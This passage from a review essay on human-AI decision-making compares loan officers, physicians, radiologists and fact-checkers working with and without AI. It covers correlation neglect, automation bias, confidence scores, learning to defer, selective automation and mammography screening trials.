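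The versions with feedback had an average synergy of 0.12, compared with −0.17 for those without. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Perhaps people can use an explanation only after seeing how often similar ones are wrong. But no experiment assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may account for the difference.

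Even if feedback helps, it may not produce synergy. Using detailed data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI when they received useful signals about its accuracy. But someone who always follows the AI will only match it, and to beat it she has to learn where it goes wrong. Loan officers are badly placed to learn this because they get so little feedback on their decisions.

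Employees also differ from participants in ways that could shift the results in either direction. They have months to get used to the system, and their pay or promotion may depend on how well they do. A loan officer who expects blame for bad loans might check the software more carefully than a volunteer would. She might also follow its recommendations more often, because she can point to them if a loan goes bad. Experiments that last an hour or less cannot show which effect is stronger.

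### Physicians with and without AI

A medical trial, now mainly of historical interest, shows how large the loss can be. In late 2023 Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who did not know who had written each answer scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

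The trial was too small to show that GPT-4 made no difference to the physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three attempts at each of six cases. The researchers had also refined their instructions to the model beforehand, while the physicians had to write their own. Part of the gap may therefore reflect better instructions rather than how the physicians used its answers.

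In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would do better if the AI worked with them as a colleague. They used the same kind of cases and the same scoring, with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for this role. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI could then write a comparison pointing out where they disagreed. Some physicians saw the AI's opinion first, while others gave their own answer before seeing it. Both groups did clearly better than physicians with conventional resources. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12.

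In a more recent trial, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model. For *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, they asked 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists, to list up to three possible diagnoses for difficult cases. Those in the AI group answered, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. Only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Physicians more often failed to adopt correct suggestions. In the 178 instances where the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the physician corrected the answer only 85 times.

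The table gives the scores from all three trials. The last column shows the percentage by which assistance closed the gap between physicians and the AI, so synergy would require a figure above 100 per cent.

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
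| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone, 90 per cent in their summary and 87 per cent in their results. They found no significant difference between the AI alone and physicians using AI, but with samples of this size, that does not show the two were equal. Bentegeac and colleagues describe their comparison with GPT-5 as unadjusted, meaning it does not account for differences between physicians or for each physician judging several cases, but the gap of nearly 20 percentage points is still large.

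Other medical studies mostly support the finding that people do better with AI than without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI assistance raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians with GPT-4 also did better on questions about how to manage a patient, which have no clear right answers. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

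People do not always perform better with an AI's help, however. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but giving them its output did not make them more accurate on average.

In the trials with written cases, the AI also relied on the work of a clinician, who had already examined the patient, decided which facts mattered and written them down. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician. The AI's lead may be smaller outside such tests. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

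### What to expect before testing

A bank that has not run its own test can reasonably expect its officers to do better with the software than without it, but it has no similar reason to expect them to do better than the software alone. The experiments suggest that if the software is clearly better than the officers, and they simply see its answer and then decide, they will probably make more mistakes than the software would alone. Anyone who wants to keep officers in that role for the sake of accuracy should therefore have to show that they improve it.

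Most of the experiments measured only average performance, so they would have missed one way people can help. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very costly errors. In the earlier insurance example, the software's 200 mistakes cost $1.19 million, and just 10 of them accounted for $1 million. Suppose adjusters review the software's decisions, catch 5 of those 10 mistakes and introduce 200 new ones that cost $1,000 each. The number of mistakes rises from 200 to 395, but their total cost falls to $890,000. The adjusters would reduce the insurer's losses if their review cost less than $300,000, although they would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

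## Why people make poor use of better advice

A loan officer who does worse than the software advising her is combining its estimate badly with what she already believes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, in which Saurabh Amin and colleagues model this problem, splits the effect of advice into two parts:

gain from advice = value of its new information − cost of misusing it

The value of advice is the most it could reduce a decision-maker's errors if she used it perfectly. This value is never negative, because she could ignore the advice. If she loses more than this value by using the advice imperfectly, she would have done better without it.

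The value of an AI's advice also depends on what the decision-maker already knows, so it can be small even when the system is very accurate. An AI that detects the same signs in an X-ray as an expert may outperform most doctors and still give the expert almost no new information.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags her, the probability that she has the disease is 6.5 per cent, because healthy patients are much more common. If both flag her, and they relied on different evidence, the probability rises to 83.1 per cent.

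Now suppose that the physician and the AI react to the same shadows on the same X-rays, so they always flag the same patients. The second flag adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5 per cent. A physician who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will think it is 83.1 per cent.

Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people make this mistake when combining several sources, and research showing that people also make it in financial decisions. A loan officer can easily make it because the software gives her a number without listing which of the facts behind it she has already read.

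### A model of advice

Imagine that an officer and the bank's software each estimate next year's profits for a small firm that wants a loan. Each of them has a certain number of facts about the firm, and every fact is equally informative. The model describes the situation with four quantities:

- **t0** is the precision of the estimate that anyone could make before looking at the firm, for example from the average profits of similar firms.
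- **tH** is the precision of the officer's own evidence.
- **tA** is the precision of the software's evidence.
- **L** is the information overlap, the share of the software's facts that the officer already has.

Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors, so a higher precision means that estimates are usually closer to the truth. The loss is the average squared error. For the three arrangements it is

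human alone: 1/(t0 + tH)

AI alone: 1/(t0 + tA)

human with AI, ignoring overlap: 1/T + 2L·tA/T², where T = t0 + tH + tA

In the last formula, 1/T is the loss the officer would have if she didn't already know any of the software's facts. The other term is the extra loss from the overlap. It grows with L because the software then gives her fewer new facts and she counts more facts twice. She knows exactly how precise she and the software are, and her only mistake is ignoring the overlap.

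An officer who allowed for the overlap perfectly would have a loss of 1/(t0 + tH + n), where n is the precision of what the software's estimate adds to her own:

n = (1 − L)²/(1/tA − L²/tH)

Let t0 = 1 and tH = 2, and let each unit of precision stand for ten facts, so the officer has 20. The table shows her loss with each of three systems.

| | tA = 2, L = 0.4 | tA = 4, L = 0.4 | tA = 1, L = 0.8 |
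|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| AI alone | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Human with AI, ignoring overlap | 0.264 | 0.208 | 0.350 |
| Human with AI, combining perfectly | 0.259 | 0.195 | 0.327 |
| Value of new information | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.006 |
| Cost of misuse | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The first system also has 20 facts, 8 of which the officer already knows. She and the system are equally good alone, and they show synergy because they do better together, even though she does not account for the overlap.

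The second system has 40 facts, and the officer knows 16 of them. Her loss falls further, to 0.208, but the software alone now does better, at 0.200. She still has four facts that the software lacks, and if she combined the two estimates perfectly, her loss would be 0.195. But she acts as if she had 60 separate facts when there are only 44, and this error raises her loss by more than her four extra facts could lower it. With these values of t0, tH and L, the software alone does better than the officer once tA passes about 3.6.

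The officer does worse with the third system's advice than she did alone, and her loss rises from 0.333 to 0.350. She already knows eight of the software's ten facts, so she gains two and counts eight twice. At this level of overlap, advice harms her when tA is below 1.8. In the model, even weak advice helps when the overlap is below one half.

If the overlap is above about 0.83, having the officer decide with the software's help is never the best arrangement. The bank should let her decide without it until the software becomes more precise than she is, and then let the software decide alone.

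Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This holds only if the software has access to enough evidence. Suppose half of the officer's 20 facts come from visits and phone calls that nobody records, and the other ten make up 40 per cent of everything the software could ever use. The software can then use at most 25 facts, so its precision can't rise above 2.5 and never reaches 3.6. Even at its best, the software alone has a loss of 0.286, compared with 0.248 for the officer with the software.

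### When the assumptions fail

The model treats the overlap as fixed while the software improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that a better system draws more facts at random from the same pool, so the share that people already know stays about the same. But a bank can change the pool. If it replaced eight of the 40-fact system's facts that the officer knew with eight that were new to her, the overlap would fall to 0.2 and her loss with the software would fall to 0.176, which is lower than the software's loss alone. The bank could also lose this advantage unintentionally if officers came to trust the software and stopped phoning employers, because they would then know nothing that the software lacks.

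The officer in the model also never learns. A real officer might notice that the software tends to agree with her when the firm's accounts look good, and start to discount its agreement in those cases. The more she learned, the closer her loss would get to 0.195. The software alone would never be more accurate than an officer who combined the evidence perfectly, but 0.195 is only about 2 per cent better than 0.200, so the bank might still not want to pay her to review every file.

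Squared error is a natural measure for an estimate of profits, but many decisions are yes or no, and an error then matters only if it changes the decision. If the bank refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 14 per cent, an officer who counts evidence twice can put a 5 per cent risk at 2 per cent and still decide correctly. If she puts a 16 per cent risk at 12 per cent, she approves a loan that she should refuse. One can still subtract the harm done by misuse from the value of the new information, but the points at which advice begins to help, or the software should take over, would be different.

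### What radiologists did with an AI's estimates

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how 227 radiologists combined an AI's estimates with their own. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but seeing its output did not make them more accurate on average.

The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. With each X-ray, the researchers provided the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. In part of the experiment, the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

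Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and the best statistical combination of its estimates and theirs would have been more accurate than 86 per cent. Seeing the AI's estimates did influence the radiologists, narrowing the gap between their answers and the AI's by 18 per cent.

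The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and worse when it gave a middling one. They also did better with the AI if they had been unsure on their own, and worse if they had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. Extra information would not make someone who combined the evidence correctly do worse in whole groups of cases.

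To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared several formulas for how they revised their estimates. The one that fitted best was

log odds after = 0.88 × log odds before + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

Odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that she doesn't, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. The AI's evidence is the factor by which its estimate would change the odds if that estimate were independent of the radiologist's reading. Someone who correctly combined two independent opinions would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight, but they also treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

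Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of fluid in the lungs, and the AI's evidence is strong enough to multiply the odds by ten. If this evidence is entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to 71 per cent, but the formula predicts that she will raise it to only 35 per cent. If the evidence only reflects what she had already seen, she should stay at 20 per cent, but the formula still predicts 35 per cent. The same habit therefore makes her rely on the AI too little in the first case and too much in the second.

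The radiologist can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and that she puts this patient's risk at 40 per cent while the AI puts it at 30. If they both based their estimates on the same shadow, the AI's lower estimate is a reason to think the shadow is less worrying than she thought. But 30 per cent is well above the 10 per cent average, so as an independent opinion it would count as further evidence of disease. The formula raises her estimate from 40 per cent to about 50.

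The researchers checked this explanation by sorting the cases by whether ignoring the overlap should help or hurt. Where they expected the AI to help, the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the overall average error was 0.22. Where they expected harm, it rose by 0.042. The formula predicted both directions correctly, but it predicted an improvement of only 0.018 in the first group, so it explains the direction of the effects better than their size. The researchers did not register the formula before they saw the data. To test whether carelessness was to blame, they offered some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference.

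An experiment with a simpler task suggests that people don't always revise their beliefs in this way. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. An AI then told them only whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and they could revise their estimate. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's answer. They moved furthest when they had been nearly certain and the AI disagreed with them. When the AI answered "over 21", people who had already put the probability above about 62 per cent hardly moved.

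These participants mostly ignored agreement, which is evidence against the theory that people mistake agreement for confirmation. The type of formula Agarwal and colleagues used also fitted these data less well than two alternatives in which people adjust their belief until it is compatible with the recommendation. The form of the advice may explain the difference. A radiologist who sees "30 per cent" has a number to combine with her own, while someone who hears "more likely over 21" when she already thinks so may feel she has learned nothing. A bank should therefore not assume that its officers will treat a recommendation to approve as they would a risk score.

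### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Perhaps the radiologists underused the AI because they disliked taking advice from a machine. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the human alternative. But in 2019, Logg and colleagues reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

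Later reviews suggest that both can be right. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average (d = −0.21). Their responses depended on the type of task and on what researchers called the AI.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and that the task does not require attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer a person. MIT Sloan reports that the evidence came from more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and that people tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist painted a picture.

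This would also explain why seeing an algorithm's mistakes matters, since a visible mistake makes it seem less capable. A loan officer may remember the bad loan the software recommended and never learn that some customers she refused would have repaid. Officers may also accept the software's forecasts for standard car loans but resist them for loans to family businesses, because they believe each business is different.

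But these studies mostly asked what people prefer, and people can like an AI and still use it badly. In the radiologist experiment, only 16 per cent of participants thought the AI was inaccurate and only 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in practice. Yet participants gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, even before allowing for the overlap. Persuading a bank's officers to welcome the software may not teach them how much to move their estimates.

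People's confidence in their own answers may matter more than their attitudes to machines. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated how sure they were of their first answer and then saw an AI's answer. When the two differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 per cent. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. Sticking with an answer one is sure of is sensible if one's confidence is a good guide to being right. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work on their own participants, in which radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would gain.

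### Accepting wrong answers

People can also trust a machine too much. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 40 mammograms. Each mammogram came with what looked like an AI's rating, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, but most of their answers were still wrong when the supplied rating was wrong.

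These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how often the radiologists would have been right with no suggestion. The AI was also wrong in 30 per cent of cases, in a pattern the researchers chose. But the same paper cites a study in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had correctly identified without it.

In the trial with kidney specialists described earlier, by contrast, wrong suggestions almost never led physicians to give up a correct answer. Writing down their own diagnoses before they saw the AI's suggestions may have protected them, although the trials differed in too many other ways to be sure. Writing down an answer first could also make people too reluctant to change it, which may be why the specialists passed over so many correct suggestions.

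Automation bias may partly reflect a general tendency to follow advice, whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues wrote all the medical advice themselves but told some participants that it came from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate whether or not they thought an AI had given it. If this holds outside medicine, a bank whose staff follow wrong advice from software wouldn't solve that problem by replacing the software with a senior colleague who was wrong just as often.

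### Showing how sure the AI is

If people can't tell when to follow an AI, one remedy is to show them a confidence score for each answer. Whether this helps depends on what information the score contains.

Suppose that software judges 80 per cent of loans correctly and reports 80 per cent confidence in every one. It is well calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy, but a loan officer cannot use identical scores to decide which recommendations to question. For that, she needs software that reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, a property that researchers call metacognitive sensitivity.

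Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much this property matters. They showed 110 people animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. In each round, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, had the chance to change their own answer, and then learned the right one. The researchers assigned each participant one of five AIs. They measured sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

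| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's answers. When the AI gave informative confidence scores, they did much better with it than either could alone. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, but it helped them more than an AI that was right 66 per cent of the time and had less informative confidence scores. A bank that always buys the most accurate software could therefore end up with worse decisions if its officers make the final choice.

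However, the conditions were unusually favourable. Few real systems have a sensitivity of 0.99, and loan officers rarely learn the right answer within seconds. Li and Steyvers also show mathematically that the advantage disappears when a person has nothing useful to contribute, because she should then always follow the AI, so only its accuracy matters.

Confidence scores can also be less useful when people and the AI have the same weaknesses. In a study that *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews, users accepted more of the recommendations with high scores and fewer of those with low scores, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If the software is unsure about a firm because its accounts are incomplete, an officer who has only the same accounts can't do much with the warning. She needs more information, which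 she might get by phoning the firm's bank.

Having the AI express doubt in words has not worked reliably either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged answers made users less confident and less willing to accept the AI's output, but no more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident when the AI was more certain, but explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. More specific explanations may work better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing particular evidence in a question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 per cent.

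The AI in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues already showed radiologists its confidence as probabilities, but they still became less accurate when those probabilities were near the middle of the range. One response is to hide the AI's output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making decisions about acute respiratory failure. Withholding inaccurate predictions appeared to recover part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them, although for treatment decisions the improvement could have been due to chance. But clinicians also missed more patients who needed attention, especially if they had not used AI before. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

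### Too much reliance and too little at once

An organisation's staff can therefore wrongly follow the software in some cases and wrongly overrule it in others. The same person can make both mistakes, as the radiologist who moved from 20 to 35 per cent showed. But employees differ in whether the AI helps them. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48 per cent of the radiologists improved on average with it and the rest did not.

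*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows the ordinary work of 389 radiologists at one large hospital system, who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs over twelve years. The hospitals introduced AI between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97 per cent of cases when it found no clot, but in only 84 per cent when it found one. In the first year they rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported, though this share later fell.

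The rates of agreement do not show that radiologists trusted the AI too much when it found nothing and too little when it found something. If most scans show no clot, radiologists would agree with most of the negative results even if they never looked at the AI's output. Agreement also does not show who was right. According to the study, the fall in rejections could reflect either learning or automation bias. To find out which, a hospital would have to check a sample of the scans independently, including some on which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

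In the loan example from the previous section, officers using the software made 150 mistakes, by accepting 80 of its wrong answers and overturning 70 of its right ones. A manager who notices the 80 accepted errors may warn the officers against blind trust. If they respond by overturning twice as many answers of both kinds, they will correct 80 of the software's 120 mistakes but overturn 140 of its right answers, and their total mistakes will rise to 180.

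If the manager instead tells the officers to trust the software more, and they overturn half as many right answers and half as many wrong ones, the total falls to 135 mistakes. If they followed this advice completely, they would accept every answer and make the same 120 mistakes as the software alone. The officers can beat the software only if they get better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. If they still corrected 40 wrong answers but overturned only 20 right ones, they would make 100 mistakes.

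## Dividing cases between the AI and people

Officers who review every application may make more mistakes than the software would alone, but the bank could ask them to decide only some applications. The fourth premise of the argument for letting the AI decide alone is that an organisation cannot bring people in only where they help. Selective automation is an attempt to involve people only where they help, by having the AI decide some cases alone and people decide the rest. It differs from letting people reverse the AI's decisions because it assigns each case to the AI or a person before a decision is made.

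Suppose the bank's software is 99 per cent accurate on 700 of 1,000 applications and 75 per cent accurate on the other 300, and reports lower confidence on those 300. Officers are 85 per cent accurate on both groups. The table shows the number of mistakes.

| | 700 easy applications | 300 hard applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Officers alone | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| AI decides easy ones, officers decide hard ones | 7 | 45 | 52 |
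| The same split, with officers 70% accurate on hard ones | 7 | 90 | 97 |

Officers make almost twice as many mistakes as the software overall, but the bank still does best if it sends them the 300 applications on which they are more accurate.

However, applications that are hard for the software may also be hard for people. If officers are right about only 70 per cent of the hard applications, the split makes 97 mistakes, and the bank should let the software decide everything. The officers' average accuracy could still be 85 per cent, because they might be right about 91 per cent of the easy applications. Officers who were right about 80 per cent of the hard applications but only 60 per cent of the easy ones would average 66 per cent, far below the software's 92 per cent, yet the split would make only 67 mistakes. The bank needs to know whether its officers are right about more than 75 per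 cent of the applications it sends them, and their average accuracy does not show this.

### Learning to defer

A low confidence score shows that the software is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show whether an officer is likely to be right. Developers using standard methods trained a model to pass on cases based only on the model's own performance. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed learning to defer, a method in which developers train the model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including people's errors on the cases they receive.

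The system has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which determines whether to use that answer or send the case to a person. During training, a wrong final answer counts as one error, whoever gave it. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the ideal rule is to send a case to the person when

probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the AI's best answer is right

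where both probabilities refer to that kind of case.

The officers in the earlier example, who are right about 70 per cent of the hard applications, might be 90 per cent accurate on the 100 from local businesses and 60 per cent accurate on the 200 from businesses elsewhere. The software is 75 per cent accurate on both groups. A rule based only on the software's confidence sends the officers all 300. A system that had learned how the officers' accuracy differs between the groups would send them only the local applications. The officers would then make 10 mistakes and the software 57, so the total across all applications, easy and hard, would fall from 97 to 67.

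*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to train such a system from a sample of an expert's decisions. It also notes that the expert may have information the model lacks, so the model has to predict, without that information, when she will do better. The bank would also face the selective labels problem, because it does not know whether the applicants its officers refused would have repaid.

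### Choosing what to automate and what to show

People's accuracy can also change with the cases they receive and what the AI tells them about each one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, developed a method that allows for this. Two of them also worked on the radiologist experiment described earlier. Their method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true:

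1. Calibrate the AI's scores using cases with known answers, so that statements with a score of 80 per cent are true 80 per cent of the time.
2. Show people the AI's score, x, and measure how often they are right at each level of it. Call this V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. With a score of either 80 or 20 per cent, for example, the AI's answer is right 80 per cent of the time.
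4. Automate the cases on which the AI alone is more accurate, and send people the rest.
5. Use the shape of V to choose how precisely to report the AI's score on the cases people decide.

Someone who used the score perfectly would never do worse than the AI, so the fourth step automates a case only if people use the score poorly.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI gives them, not on how it words the message or which scores it has averaged. This assumption lets the researchers predict how well people would do under arrangements that nobody has tried.

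### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024 Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 Americans, recruited online, to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, and about 65 per cent were true. Participants saw a score from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The participants could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and more accurate assessments improved their chance of winning another $20.

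Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent the AI would have achieved alone. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI's score was 50 per cent, so its answer was no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62 per cent of the time. When the score was below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow the AI.

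Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on statements the AI scored at 100 per cent than on those it scored at 50 per cent. This reduced effort made their own evidence only slightly less accurate. Overconfidence did more harm. Of the statements that participants said were definitely false, 29 per cent were true. In an analysis they had not planned, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1.

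In the radiologist experiment, by contrast, the main problem was that people gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice.

Here, precise scores were better than vaguer ones, even if they made people work less. Suppose the AI scores half of a set of statements at 24 per cent and the other half at 81 per cent. According to the estimates of V, people who saw those scores would be right about 76 per cent of the time on average. If the AI instead reported the average score of about 52 per cent for every statement, people would be right only about 63 per cent of the time.

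In September 2024 the researchers tested their predictions on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table shows four of these arrangements and the AI alone. For statements the AI decided, the researchers calculated its accuracy from its calibrated scores.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's score | 68.9% |
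| People decide everything with the AI's score | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| Selective automation, people do not see the AI's score | 74.7% |
| Selective automation, people see the AI's score | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, so premise 4 was false for this task. But showing people the AI's scores for the statements they decided added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Those scores were all near the middle of the range, so they gave people little information. Even a formula that made the best use of the AI's scores and people's own assessments would have reached only 75.3 per cent.

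Compared with showing people every statement and score, selective automation also cut the average time they spent per statement by 55 per cent if they saw the AI's scores and by 64 per cent if they did not. An organisation could therefore choose the simpler version, in which people never see the AI's output, without losing much accuracy.

The predictions for all five arrangements were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The method underestimated how well people would do without the AI's scores, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

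People have less to add when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues obtained new scores for 5,000 of the statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and let it search the web. On its own, the model was 86.4 per cent accurate. Using the 2024 measurements of V, they predicted that accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent if people decided every statement with the help of the model's scores. With selective automation, people would decide 13.9 per cent of the statements and accuracy would be 86.7 per cent.

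An organisation might not want to pay people to judge one statement in seven for a gain of less than half a percentage point. The prediction also assumes that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's, which the researchers have not tested. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 per cent, because the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers checked.

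### Sorting mammograms

Breast-cancer screening provides evidence from real work. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms, most of which show no sign of cancer. An AI can help a clinic decide which mammograms need more of the radiologists' attention.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. It never cleared a woman by itself, so the trial tested a way of dividing radiologists' attention between cases rather than letting the AI decide some cases alone.

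*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports a trial in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had a 44 per cent lower reading workload. But screening can find more cancers without benefiting patients, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

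*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as they had set out to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

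Screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group. The improvement appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. This suggests that it did not come from detecting more harmless cancers. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*, Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, calls for studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness.

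In the German PRAIM study, radiologists still read every examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 56.7 per cent of examinations as normal and 1.5 per cent as highly suspicious, and gave no prediction for the rest. It showed an alert only when a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal.

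When at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. They recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

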